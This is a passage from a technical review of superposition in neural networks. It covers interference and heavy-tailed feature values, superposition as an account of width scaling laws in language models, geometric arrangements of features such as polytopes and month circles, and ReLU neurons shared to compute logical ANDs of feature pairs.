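The term v̄² + σ² in the interference variance is the second moment of the values, which is the average of their squares. Suppose that an active feature has value 1 in 99.9% of cases and 100 in the remaining 0.1%. The second moment is then about 11, and with 50 active features the formula gives an interference variance of about 550/m. But the variance is only 50/m for the roughly 95% of inputs that contain no large value, and at least 10,000/m for the other 5%. An offset based on 550/m is therefore too strict for most inputs and too lenient for the rest.

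If the second moment is infinite, several steps fail. There is no finite standard deviation from which to set the offset. The largest value dominates the interference, so the sum never approaches a bell curve. The average squared error from leaving a feature out is also infinite, so the trade-off behind the critical width becomes a comparison of two infinite quantities. A real training run uses finitely many examples, and its outcome would depend heavily on the few largest values.

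A heavy tail with a finite second moment is a milder case. Every overlap still shrinks as 1/√m, whatever the values are, so the loss should still fall as 1/m once the layer is wide enough. The logarithm would disappear, because it comes from how quickly a Gaussian tail falls off. With a power-law tail, balancing leakage against offset gives a power of n instead of E log(n/E). That power approaches n as the tail gets closer to having an infinite second moment, and little superposition is needed in a layer with nearly n dimensions.

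### Unequal frequencies

Features can differ in how often they are active as well as in how strong they are when active. To study frequency, Guo and colleagues made the probability that the i-th most frequent feature is active proportional to i^(−ε) and held the average number of active features at 10. As ε increased, the critical width rose and the loss fell.

The delay occurs because layers store the most frequent features first. Leaving out a very rare feature barely increases the loss, so storing it is worthwhile only in a wider layer.

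The loss falls because the network divides its dimensions unevenly. Frequent features get more leverage and therefore receive less interference. They need less filtering, so their directions are shorter and their offsets closer to zero. A theory that treats all stored features alike predicts no change in the leading loss, so the uneven allocation appears to cause the drop. Guo and colleagues' calculation for small differences in frequency correctly predicted the sign of each adjustment at every width they tested, but overestimated its size. The differences were not small even at ε = 0.2, where the most frequent feature was on about five times as often as the average one.

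Stored and missing features form two distinct groups only up to about ε = 1. At ε = 2, the lengths of the directions vary smoothly from frequent to rare features, with no clear line between the groups. Word frequencies and the frequencies of many sparse autoencoder latents follow power laws with exponents close to 1, so real language lies near the edge of the range in which the toy model has a distinct transition.

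### A prediction about language models

The 1/m law has the strongest case for carrying over from toy models to real networks. As language models grow, their loss, which measures how badly they predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), falls roughly as a power of their size. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, proposed that superposition is an important cause of this scaling law.

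They first trained toy autoencoders with 10,240 features and widths from 8 to 1,024. To control the amount of superposition, they changed weight decay, a term in training that normally shrinks the weights. With ordinary decay, the network stored only the most frequent features, and its loss was close to the total contribution of the features it left out. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^(−α), with α above 1, that loss ideally falls with width m as m^(−(α−1)), so the exponent depends on the data.

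A reversed decay term pushed every direction towards length 1, which forced all the features into superposition. Because squared overlaps shrink as 1/m, the loss then fell roughly as 1/m whether frequencies declined exponentially, as a power law or linearly. But when frequencies were very uneven, with α above about 1.5, the exponent was closer to 2(α − 1). Liu and colleagues observed this pattern but did not derive it rigorously. Later work by Guo and colleagues shows that full representation, and the 1/m law with it, can also arise without the reversed decay if the layer is wide enough.

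To test the prediction on language models, Liu and colleagues treated each token as a feature whose direction is its row of the output matrix, which turns the last layer's activations into scores for the next token. They examined models from four open families (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia) with roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters. Every token's row had appreciable length, although the vocabulary was far larger than the width. The average squared overlap was roughly 1/m, but the data were so noisy that the researchers did not fit a line.

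They then measured the loss of these models on four text collections and fitted

L = C/m^a + constant,

with one exponent a and one coefficient C for all the models, and a separate constant for each of the 16 pairs of family and collection. The constant covers whatever does not depend on size, such as the unpredictability of the text. The exponent came out at 0.91 ± 0.04. For Chinchilla, a family that DeepMind trained to study scaling, they converted a published exponent for parameter count into one for width and got 0.88 ± 0.06.

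Wider models usually have more layers, so these exponents mix the effects of width and depth. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, separated the two effects by fitting about 200 Chinchilla results with one term each for width, depth and amount of data. The width exponent was 0.98 ± 0.08 and the depth exponent 1.2 ± 0.3. They attribute the depth term to many similar layers averaging out one another's errors, which does not involve superposition.

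| Data | Width exponent | How it was obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Toy model, exponential frequencies | 1.01 ± 0.05 | Loss against width |
| Toy model, power-law frequencies | 1.0 ± 0.1 | Loss against width |
| Toy model, linearly declining frequencies | 0.89 ± 0.05 | Loss against width |
| OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia | 0.91 ± 0.04 | Joint fit; depth not separated |
| Chinchilla | 0.88 ± 0.06 | Converted from parameter count; depth not separated |
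| Chinchilla | 0.98 ± 0.08 | Width, depth and data fitted separately |

This is good evidence that the scaling law carries over, but the evidence for the mechanism is weaker. Random directions also have squared overlaps of about 1/m, so finding such overlaps in the output matrix doesn't show that they cause the loss. Liu, Liu and Gore measured overlaps only in that matrix, whereas the loss depends on every layer.

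The test also provides little evidence about continuous values, because next tokens, like the word pairs in the previous section, are either on or off and never occur together.

Even if the superposition account is right, it explains only part of the scaling. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, combine inverse laws for width and depth with a one-third power law for training time or data. Under their formula, when a fixed computation budget is divided optimally, half of the reducible loss comes from limited training, a third from limited width and a sixth from limited depth. They fixed the exponents before fitting Pythia, so those fits show only that the data are compatible with them. They also call the width and depth results for Pythia less conclusive than the training-time result, because the family covers a limited range of sizes.

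### Rival explanations

Some older theories derive scaling laws from power laws in the data. A model learns common words, facts or skills first, and a larger model also learns rarer ones. The scaling exponent then depends on how quickly frequencies decline, as it did in the toy model without superposition.

In *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, Enoch and Dohmatob (2026) show that this can happen even when directions overlap. Their model predicts the next word from the current word alone. Each word has a fixed random vector, and training adjusts only the linear map that reads these vectors. There are more words than dimensions, so the vectors overlap. When word frequencies are proportional to i^(−α) with α above 1, the approximation error in their equations still falls as m^(−(α−1)), because the best linear fit gives frequent words most of the leverage. So overlap alone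 doesn't guarantee an exponent of 1. The exponent also depends on how the network reads the directions and divides its dimensions among them.

For α below 1 and a very large vocabulary, the same equations predict almost no improvement until the width is a substantial fraction of the vocabulary size. Enoch and Dohmatob measured α at about 0.94 in two text collections, and their predicted curves closely matched experiments on both. It is therefore hard to explain the width scaling of language models by word frequencies alone, since the measured width exponent is about 0.9, not close to zero. The older theories could still hold if the relevant units are concepts or skills rather than words. But the frequencies of those units would have to fall off with an α of about 2 to give an exponent near 1, and there is no agreed list of such units to measure.

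Statistical averaging can also produce a 1/m law. If many parts of a network do the same job with independent errors, the average squared error is inversely proportional to the number of parts. Liu, Liu and Gore discuss models of this kind, but argue that they apply mainly to networks with more capacity than their task requires, whereas language models have too little room for everything they could represent. That is plausible, but we can't tell from the fitted exponent which regime language models are in.

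Other scaling laws concern data or training time, so they compete less directly with the width law. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, predict how loss falls with the amount of data from two measurements of text: how quickly correlations between tokens fade with distance, and how much a longer context reduces uncertainty about the next token. Their formula has no adjustable parameters, and it matched models trained from scratch on two text collections. Liu and Gore suggest that such data-dependent exponents hold early in training and that a universal exponent of one third applies later. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) argues that superposition itself makes the exponent for training time less dependent on the data. In its linear toy model, that exponent depends on the data's statistics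 when there is no superposition, but mixing the features removes this dependence.

An experiment could distinguish between the main accounts of width by training language models of several widths on texts with different frequency distributions, while keeping depth and the rest of the training setup fixed. If superposition sets the law, moderate changes in frequency should change the coefficient C but leave the exponent near 1, whereas under the older theories the exponent should change. Liu and Gore call for controlled measurements of this kind, mainly to learn what determines the coefficients.

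## How feature directions are arranged: polytopes, clusters, circles and curves

Many arrangements of feature directions have the same average overlap, so the calculations so far don't determine which features lie close together and which lie far apart. The arrangement depends on the data. Toy models trained on independent features arrange them in small regular shapes that keep positive overlaps low. In language models, related features lie close together, and the months of the year form a ring.

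### Why independent features form regular shapes

Suppose feature i is active at value 1 and every other feature is off. If all features are equally important, the squared error of the 2022 autoencoder is

(1 − ReLU(|wᵢ|² + bᵢ))² + Σⱼ≠ᵢ ReLU(wⱼ·wᵢ + bⱼ)².

With directions of length 1 and offsets of zero, the first term is zero and the sum penalises only positive overlaps. In a small model with very sparse features, few inputs have more than one active feature, so training mainly has to keep directions from pointing the same way. Elhage and colleagues compare this to the Thomson problem, which is to find how electrons arrange themselves on a sphere when they repel one another.

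At most 2m directions in m dimensions can avoid positive overlaps. One arrangement that reaches this maximum has m perpendicular axes with one feature at each end of every axis. The two features on an axis form an antipodal pair, like the pair that shared one dimension in the earlier example. Elhage and colleagues trained autoencoders with 400 equal features in 30 dimensions and found antipodal pairs over a wide range of sparsity levels.

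If the features are even rarer, the network stores more than 2m of them despite some positive overlap. In the pentagon, neighbouring features overlap by 0.31 and the other pairs by −0.81, and a small negative offset removes the interference between neighbours.

To find such shapes in 30 dimensions, Elhage and colleagues calculated a dimensionality for each feature,

Dᵢ = |wᵢ|² / Σⱼ(ŵᵢ·wⱼ)²,

where ŵᵢ is wᵢ rescaled to length 1. The denominator measures how much all the features, including i itself, use the direction of feature i. A feature with a dimension to itself scores 1, and each member of an antipodal pair scores 1/2. The scores clustered at a few fractions that match regular shapes:

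| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Dimensionality of each feature | Overlaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 | −0.33 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 | −0.5 |
| Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | −1 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 | 0.31 and −0.81 |
| Square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted) | 8 | 3 | 3/8 | Positive and negative |

Larger arrangements were often combinations of these shapes in perpendicular subspaces. For example, seven features in three dimensions can form a pentagon and an antipodal pair at right angles to it. Their dimensionalities add up to 5 × 2/5 + 2 × 1/2 = 3. Features in different subspaces don't interfere with each other, so only the few others in the same subspace can interfere with a given feature.

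Elhage and colleagues wrote that some of this seemed "too elegant to be true". The shapes are sensitive to differences between features. When one feature of a pentagon became rarer, the others moved closer to it. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer, the best arrangement switched to two antipodal pairs, with the rare feature left out. The frequencies of SAE latents in language models differ by far more than a factor of 2.5, so we shouldn't expect perfect pentagons in these models even if the features were independent.

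### What the spectral theory proves

*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) explains why the features split into separate groups. It studies the matrix F = WWᵀ, whose eigenvalues measure the features' total squared length along different directions. In its example of five features in three dimensions, rock, paper and scissors form a triangle in a plane, and heads and tails form an antipodal pair perpendicular to it. F has eigenvalue 3/2 for every direction in the plane and 2 along the perpendicular axis.

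In terms of F, the dimensionality is Dᵢ = |wᵢ|⁴/(wᵢᵀFwᵢ). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

|wᵢ|⁴ ≤ (wᵢᵀFwᵢ)(wᵢᵀF⁻¹wᵢ), and therefore Dᵢ ≤ wᵢᵀF⁻¹wᵢ.

The right-hand side is the leverage of feature i, which also explained the excess cross-talk of released dictionaries. The leverages sum to m, so the dimensionalities sum to at most m. Their sum equals m only if the two sides are equal for every feature, which requires each direction to be an eigenvector of F.

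If a network uses its full capacity in this sense, every feature lies in a single eigenspace of F, and features with different eigenvalues are perpendicular. The features within an eigenspace form a tight frame, which means that together they cover all directions of that subspace equally. Each feature's dimensionality is |wᵢ|²/λ, where λ is its eigenvalue, so it is 2/3 for rock and 1/2 for heads.

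The theorem applies only to networks that reach the maximum, so Ivanov and colleagues trained 3,200 autoencoders with 1,024 features, widths from 16 to 512 and many levels of sparsity. The dimensionalities added up to nearly m in all of them, with a slight shortfall when the features were very sparse. This is weaker evidence for the narrow layers, because random directions would reach about 98.6% of the maximum at width 16, but only about 67% at width 512.

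The theorem also doesn't determine the shapes. F has a single eigenvalue of 2 for fifteen perpendicular antipodal pairs, but also for many irregular arrangements of 30 directions in 15 dimensions. Reversing a direction doesn't change F either, although reversing one corner of a triangle turns two harmless overlaps of −1/2 into harmful overlaps of +1/2. Ivanov and colleagues therefore go back to the table of overlaps between features to identify a shape. They argue that tight frames are stable during training if all features are equally sparse, but they have verified only in toy models that networks reach full capacity.

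### Circles of days and months in language models

Real networks often contain the positive overlaps that these shapes avoid. Prieto and colleagues cite earlier studies in which SAE latents for related concepts formed clusters. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that some clusters have an internal order.

They were looking for features that need more than one dimension. By their definition, a two-dimensional feature is reducible if rotating the axes can split it into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude might be an example of the first kind, and two dog breeds with one direction each would be an example of the second. Points spread around a circle fit neither description, because knowing one coordinate narrows the other down to two values, and no axis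 has most points at zero.

Engels and colleagues grouped the latents of SAEs by the similarity of their directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and scored how irreducible each resulting cloud of points was. In GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a ring in the right order. By this score, these groups ranked 9th, 15th and 28th out of 1,000. Mistral 7B, a newer and larger model, also had rings of days and months.

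The rings usually appeared in the second and third principal components, which are the directions of second- and third-largest variation. The first component measured intensity, so Engels and colleagues suggest that the structure is better described as a cone. The angle around the cone gives the day, and the distance from the tip gives the intensity.

The experiment used prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" to test whether models use the rings. It covered all 49 combinations of a day with a distance of one to seven days, and all 144 combinations of a month with a distance of one to twelve months.

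| Model | Correct on days (of 49) | Correct on months (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Random guessing | 7 | 12 |

For Llama and Mistral, they took the activations at the word for the starting day or month, kept the five largest principal components, and fitted a linear map from these to points on a circle. They then replaced a prompt's point on the circle with the point for a different day or month, and set everything else in that activation vector to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as copying the entire activation vector from a prompt with the other day or month. So the position on the circle carried nearly all the information about the starting day or month that later layers used.

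Engels and colleagues also tried points inside and outside the circle, and found that the answer depended mainly on the angle. In another test, Mistral placed "very early" on a given day closer to the previous day, and "very late" closer to the next. This suggests that the circle can represent times between the seven named days.

They found few other interpretable multi-dimensional features. They could not tell whether such features are rare or have more than two dimensions, or whether their method failed to find them.

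### Why months can overlap without confusion

Neighbouring months on a twelve-point circle are 30° apart, so their directions overlap by cos 30°, or 0.87. If the months were independent features, this overlap would cause large errors. With directions of length 1 and no offset, January alone produces readouts of 0.87 for December and February and 0.5 for November and March. The total squared error is 2, twice the error of guessing zero for every month.

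But months don't occur independently. A passage about one winter may mention December, January and February together. We can adapt the readout to such runs by giving every direction a squared length of 0.9 and every readout an offset of −1.23:

| Active months | January | December and February | November and March | All other months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January, with length 1 and no offset | 1 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0 |
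| January, with the new settings | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| December, January and February, with the new settings | 1.23 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |

The new settings recover the three winter months fairly well from two dimensions, because each active month adds to the readouts of the other two. They miss January when it occurs alone, so the arrangement works if most inputs contain runs of neighbouring months rather than single months.

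Prieto and colleagues tested this mechanism on real text. Their features were the 10,000 most frequent words in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, after removing very common words such as prepositions. Each input represented 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs, with a 1 for each feature word that occurred in them and a 0 for each that did not. They trained the same autoencoder as in the 2022 study on about 1.6 million of these inputs. The features were Boolean and known exactly, but they had the correlations and frequencies of real text.

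To see why overlaps can help in such a network, leave out the ReLU for a moment. The best linear autoencoder keeps the m largest principal components of the data and discards the rest. If we measure each feature relative to its average, its readout is |wᵢ|²fᵢ plus the interference. Calling the remaining error εᵢ, we get

interference = (1 − |wᵢ|²)fᵢ − εᵢ.

If the data vary in only m directions, εᵢ is zero, and the interference supplies exactly the part of the signal that the feature's own short direction leaves out. Real text varies in more than m directions, but m directions capture much of its variation, so interference is partly signal and partly error. A ReLU with a negative offset can remove some of the error.

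This solution also needs much smaller weights. To recover features separately, the network must give each one a direction of length about 1, so the squared lengths add up to the number of stored features. For the linear solution, they add up to only m. With 10,000 words in 1,000 dimensions, the total is up to 10,000 when features are recovered separately and 1,000 for the linear solution. Weight decay therefore favours solutions in which related words support each other.

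A narrow layer has the same effect. Prieto and colleagues first trained autoencoders on twelve artificial features with the correlations of a circle. When the layer had fewer than six dimensions, the ReLU network arranged the features in a circle, as the linear one did. Between six and ten dimensions, it used antipodal pairs instead, and with twelve, all the features were perpendicular to each other. Six is the smallest number of dimensions in which twelve features fit into antipodal pairs, so the network appears to have stopped arranging features in a circle as soon as it could avoid positive overlaps.

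The networks trained on Wikipedia behaved similarly. At a width of 200, words formed distinct clusters, such as sports, verbs and proper names. The clusters were weaker at a width of 800 but reappeared with weight decay. Even words that the network represented poorly, with an R² below 0.3, clustered by meaning, because the network had stored what they shared with related words but not what distinguished them.

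The months formed a circle in both the word data and the feature directions of a network of width 1,000. Seasonal words lay near the months they occur with, so "December" helped the readout of "Christmas". If a text mentioned all twelve months, their contributions to the readout of "Christmas" nearly cancelled out.

A linear readout trained to recover the months from this network reached an R² of 0.98, although no two months had perpendicular directions. A readout from only two dimensions could hardly recover twelve on/off values that accurately, so the circle is only the most visible part of a higher-dimensional arrangement. Prieto and colleagues found a ripple in the third dimension.

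Words connected with the Beatles show how correlation and the ReLU work together. If "Beatles" or the surname of a band member is the only active word, the network barely reconstructs it, just as the circle above fails to reconstruct January when it is active alone. On real passages, however, the network reconstructs these words with an R² above 0.5. In 81% of the test passages that contained "Beatles", the surrounding words improved its readout. When the same surrounding words occur without "Beatles", the negative offset and the ReLU suppress the false signal.

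In a network of width 800, Prieto and colleagues counted the words that a readout could recover with a score of at least 0.5. A linear readout was enough for the 522 most frequent words, a case they call linear superposition. Another 4,073 words needed a nonlinear readout, and the remaining words presumably scored below 0.5 with either readout. The 522 words can't be taken as a count of those that benefit from interference, because a frequent word whose direction is nearly perpendicular to the others would also pass the linear test.

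Most words that the network recovered well therefore still depended on nonlinear filtering, as in the 2022 account. But that account did not predict the clusters and circles, because it assumed that features are independent. Continuous values cannot explain the failure, since every feature in this experiment was exactly 0 or 1.

Elhage and colleagues had already seen hints of this in 2022. Their networks put correlated features in perpendicular directions when there was room and side by side when there wasn't. When space was even tighter, the networks merged two features into a single direction for their sum. Prieto and colleagues attribute the absence of larger structures to the artificial data, whose variation, unlike that of text, was not concentrated in a few shared directions.

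### Why correlation produces a circle

Correlation explains why months cluster, but not why they form a ring. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives the ring from a symmetry. In Wikipedia, how often two months occur together, compared with chance, depends almost entirely on how many months apart they are. In a twelve-by-twelve table of these associations, each row is therefore nearly the same as the row above it, shifted by one place.

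The eigenvectors of any such table are waves. One pair of waves, a cosine and a sine, completes one cycle per year, another pair completes two, and so on. Simple word-embedding models, which learn one vector per word from co-occurrence alone, store the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. If association fades smoothly with distance, those are the slowest waves. The two main coordinates of a month t are then proportional to cos(2πt/12) and sin(2πt/12), which places the twelve months on a circle.

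The faster waves add ripples. For association that fades exponentially, Karkada and colleagues find that the wave with n cycles has an amplitude proportional to

1/√(1 + π²σ²n²),

where σ measures how slowly the association fades. By this formula, the second wave is always at least half as large as the first, so a flat circle is only a projection of the full curve. For a sequence with two ends, such as historical years, the same reasoning gives an open, rippled curve. For places whose association depends on distance, it gives a slightly curved map. The predictions agreed well with word embeddings and with the internal activations of language models.

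*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the argument to other symmetries, proving that any symmetry of the co-occurrence statistics fixes the building blocks of the learned word vectors. For major and minor chords, whose symmetries include transposition, the theory recovers the circle of fifths that appears in learned chord embeddings.

In all these cases, an ordered curve can arise from words that are either present or absent. The continuous quantity, such as the time of year, is a property of the texts, and it makes some words more likely to occur together.

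### When the network needs the quantity itself

Some tasks require the value of a continuous quantity. For example, a network can decide whether Seattle is north-west of Denver by subtracting their coordinates. Prieto and colleagues call such a quantity value-coding if a linear readout can recover it as a real number, whereas presence-coding only requires that a linear classifier can detect whether something is there.

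The number multiplying a direction means something different for a presence-coding feature than for a coordinate such as latitude. A larger value of a presence-coding feature may mean stronger evidence or greater intensity, and zero means that the feature is off. A latitude of zero means the equator, which is a location like any other. Setting small values to zero removes interference from a Boolean feature, but it would assign latitude zero to every place near the equator. Multiplying a value can also make it meaningless, for example by producing a cosine of 2.

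To rule out correlation as the cause, Prieto and colleagues designed two tasks in which no two inputs appear together more often than by chance. In the map task, a network received two of the 1,000 largest US cities and had to choose which of eight directions led from one to the other. In the arithmetic task, it received two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and had to give the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. Each city and each number had its own learned vector, and no pair appeared more than once in the data.

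Both networks nevertheless developed ordered structures. A linear readout fitted to some of the city vectors predicted the map coordinates of cities left out of the fit with an R² of 0.98. In the arithmetic network, numbers lay on circles when projected onto suitable cosine and sine directions. A circle suits this task because adding two numbers corresponds to adding their angles, and a sum that reaches 113 wraps around automatically.

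They then removed parts of the learned vectors to see which ones the networks needed:

| What remains of the learned vectors | Map: accuracy | Map: loss | Arithmetic: accuracy | Arithmetic: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97.94% | 0.0536 | 100.00% | 0.0001 |
| Only the value-coding directions | 93.16% | 0.2879 | 93.99% | 0.1649 |
| Everything except the value-coding directions | 22.43% | 6.3943 | 3.11% | 11.7464 |

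Removing over 90% of the dimensions reduced accuracy only slightly, but removing the few value-coding dimensions ruined both networks. The loss in the last row is also much higher than a network would get by giving every answer the same probability, which is about 2.1 for eight directions and 4.7 for 113 numbers. The damaged networks were therefore giving confident wrong answers. Part of the damage may come from feeding the later layers unfamiliar vectors, and not only from the missing information. The middle row doesn't have this problem, because it shows that the value-coding directions are nearly sufficient by themselves.

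Engels and colleagues propose a version of superposition that allows such features. Activations are still a sum of sparse, nearly perpendicular features, but each feature can occupy a small subspace. The sum becomes h = V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + …, where each fᵢ is a short list of numbers and Vᵢ places it in the activation space. The subspaces for the day of the week and the language of the text would then be almost perpendicular, while the seven days would share one subspace and could overlap freely within it. Overlaps between subspaces would still cause interference.

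### Curves in language models

Language models represent historical years and the number line as curves, although one straight direction would seem to be enough if a continuous quantity only had to be readable. These curves, as well as circles and surfaces, are called feature manifolds.

A curve has the advantage of keeping distant values distinct without placing them far apart in space. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) gives a theory of how distances in the activation space can relate to distances between concepts. It shows that the cosine similarity of two activation vectors may encode the length of the shortest path between them along the manifold. On a circle of months, December and January are neighbours because a short arc connects them, although their calendar numbers are eleven apart. The theory's main assumptions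 and predictions held up in tests on text embeddings and language model activations.

Ripples also make values easier to read. Karkada and colleagues show that a linear readout can recover the underlying coordinate by combining the waves, and that each faster wave adds detail. Their bound on the squared error falls as r^(−1/D), where r is the number of principal components and D is the number of dimensions of the quantity. Halving the bound therefore takes twice as many components for a date, which has one dimension, and four times as many for a position on a map, which has two.

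*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how a large model uses such a curve. It studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's language models, breaks lines in text with a fixed line width. The model receives only a sequence of tokens of different lengths, so it has to compute how many characters the current line already contains and how many more will fit.

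Early layers add up the token lengths and represent the character count on a low-dimensional curved manifold. SAE-like tools divide this curve among a family of latents that each respond to a stretch of it, much as place cells in an animal's brain each respond to one region of space. Attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, then "twist" the curves for different quantities relative to each other to estimate the distance to the end of the line. Finally, the model arranges its estimates in perpendicular directions, so that a flat boundary separates the cases where it should break the line from those where it shouldn't.

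Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues checked this account by intervening on the activations. They also found character sequences that disrupt the count, and compared them to visual illusions. Character counts are whole numbers, but the model represents them as positions along a continuous curve. A list of separate on/off features would miss the key operation in this task, which acts on the whole curve.

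### What a circle does not reveal

A ring in activation space could therefore come from words that occur together or from a task that requires an angle, and a linear readout of the angle can't distinguish these origins. Karkada and colleagues prove that coordinates are linearly readable from word vectors that reflect only co-occurrence, so such vectors would also meet the definition of value-coding. The coordinates of cities are linearly readable in language models too, and this could result from texts mentioning nearby places together, without the models needing to calculate directions.

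Prieto and colleagues propose comparing how features are arranged with how they occur together in the data. If features that lie close together also tend to be active together, as the months are in Wikipedia, correlation is enough to explain the arrangement. If the features form an ordered structure even though the inputs are uncorrelated, as in the paper's map and arithmetic tasks, the task must have produced it.

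This test is harder to apply to a language model. Karkada and colleagues removed all data on how often months occur with each other from their Wikipedia statistics, and the months' word vectors still formed a circle in the right order. (They left out May, which is also a verb.) Other words supplied the missing information. For example, "ski" occurs more often with December than with August, and "beach" more often with August. A few strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the order of the months, but number words were not.

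So we can't conclude that a task produced a ring just because the ring's members never occur together. We would have to check their associations with the whole vocabulary. A cleaner experiment would train one model on text with plenty of calendar arithmetic but no seasonal pattern, and another on seasonal text without the arithmetic. If only one model formed a ring, we would know which source is sufficient.

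Knowing how a ring arose also doesn't show what the model does with it. GPT-2 has rings of days and months, but it answers the calendar questions no better than chance. A ring that arose from word statistics could still become useful for calculation later in training. Only interventions can settle how a model uses a ring, and even a successful intervention may be weaker evidence than it seems.

Engels and colleagues changed the ring at the word for the starting month, which left open how the model then adds the months. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B, a slightly later version of the Llama model in that study, adds the months as ordinary numbers rather than by rotating around the ring, as the small arithmetic network does. Asked for the month six months after August, the model first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and only then converts 14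 into February.

The evidence comes from the last token of the question, where the model combines the two inputs at layer 18 of 32. Feucht and colleagues could not reliably find a ring for the answer at that position until layers 22 to 25. They also transferred the relevant part of the activations from the prompt "6+8=" into a question about months, and the model tended to answer February. The reverse transfer, from month questions into addition problems, produced the predicted sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high. The model gave different numbers for sums of 3 and 15, although both correspond to March, so it had not yet wrapped the sum around the year.

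This calculation does use circles, but their periods are those of decimal arithmetic, such as 2, 5 and 10, rather than 12. Feucht and colleagues found them with linear readouts trained only on addition problems. When they used these readouts to change the model's internal sum on questions about months, weekdays and hours, its answers changed accordingly, though they had to amplify the signal tenfold.

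These results are compatible with the earlier interventions. The ring at the starting month carries the month's identity to later layers, so changing it changes the answer, but the addition happens elsewhere and in another format. Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and only questions that involve adding forwards. Models may still use the ring directly in other cases, either because the model is different or because the question is, such as how many months lie between July and September.

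## Logic gates computed by shared neurons

A network that stores features usually also has to combine them. For example, a later layer may need to work out "the text is a French contract" from "the text is in French" and "the text is a contract". If all three features are Boolean, the first is the AND of the other two. Hänni and colleagues study an extreme version of this task, which they call universal AND. The input consists of F Boolean features, of which at most k are active, and one layer of ReLU neurons has to make the AND of every pair available to a linear readout. With 1,000 features, there are 499,500 pairs.

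The naive solution gives each pair its own neuron, with the output

ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1).

A neuron can compute the AND of two features x and y, each 0 or 1, as ReLU(x + y − 1). The output is 1 if both features are on. If only one is on, the sum minus 1 is 0, and if neither is on, it is −1, which the ReLU turns into 0. This method works however many features are active, but computing the AND of every pair of 1,000 features takes 499,500 neurons, one for each pair.

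### Sharing neurons between pairs

Hänni and colleagues use every neuron for many pairs of features. Each neuron reads a random subset of the features, giving each feature a weight of 1 with probability p and a weight of 0 otherwise. With a bias of −1, the neuron outputs the number of active features in its subset minus one, or zero if there are none. They read the AND of a pair by averaging the outputs of all the neurons whose subsets contain both features.

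Suppose 3 of 1,000 features are active, and 10,000 neurons each read a feature with probability 0.05. About 25 neurons then read both features in any given pair. Each neuron's output is correct unless it also reads another active feature, in which case the output may be too high.

| State of the pair | Other active features | Correct AND | Average readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both on | 1 | 1 | 1.05 |
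| One on | 2 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Neither on | 3 | 0 | 0.007 |

The error is largest when one feature of the pair is on, because one other active feature can then make a neuron fire. This error averages p times the number of other active features, with a standard deviation of about 0.06 in this example, so a threshold of 1/2 would nearly always give the right answer. With 20 active features, the output for a pair with one feature on would average 0.95 and the method would fail, so the proof relies on sparsity at this step.

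A smaller p reduces the error kp but leaves fewer neurons for each pair, since their number is dp² for a layer of width d. To reduce the error to ε and still have enough neurons for each pair, d has to grow roughly as k²/ε². It also has to grow with F, though only slowly, so that no pair ends up with too few neurons by chance. For a fixed k, the theorem gives a width of about log⁸F/ε².

For very large F, this is far below the F²/2 neurons of the naive solution, but the theorem guarantees much less at realistic sizes. Shi and colleagues point out that for a million features, log⁸F is about 25 billion using base-2 logarithms. With an error of 0.1 and a constant factor of 1, the formula would then require 2.5 trillion neurons, five times as many as the naive solution. The small example suggests that the formula greatly overestimates the number of neurons needed.

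### When the inputs are already in superposition

So far, each feature has had its own input axis. In a real network, the inputs would normally be in superposition as well, so each neuron would compute from readouts that contain interference.

Hänni and colleagues give two different sufficient widths for this case, about F^(2/3) neurons in the abstract and √F/ε² in Theorem 2, both up to logarithmic factors. A rough calculation shows where the larger exponent comes from. Ignoring logarithms, each neuron takes input from about F/√d features, and interference shifts each of these inputs by about 1/√d. If the shifts have random signs, the neuron's total input is off by about √F/d^(3/4), which is small only if d is larger than F^(2/3).

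The proof sketch for Theorem 2 uses this construction, so it doesn't seem to justify the smaller exponent, at least for random directions. But the smaller width is still achievable, because the paper's result on random networks, discussed below, allows F to be any fixed power of d if exactly k features are active. Both published widths are therefore sufficient for a single layer, but neither is the minimum.

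The exponent 2/3 also appears in Theorem 8, which covers a different task, imitating a logic circuit with many layers of F gates each. The network, including extra layers that remove accumulated errors, needs a width of about F^(2/3)k². Shi and colleagues note that the proof is only a sketch.

### Why the readout needs a margin

A feature is linearly separable if some weighted sum of the activations is always higher when the feature is on than when it is off. Hänni and colleagues set a stricter requirement, that a readout be within ε of the true value of 0 or 1.

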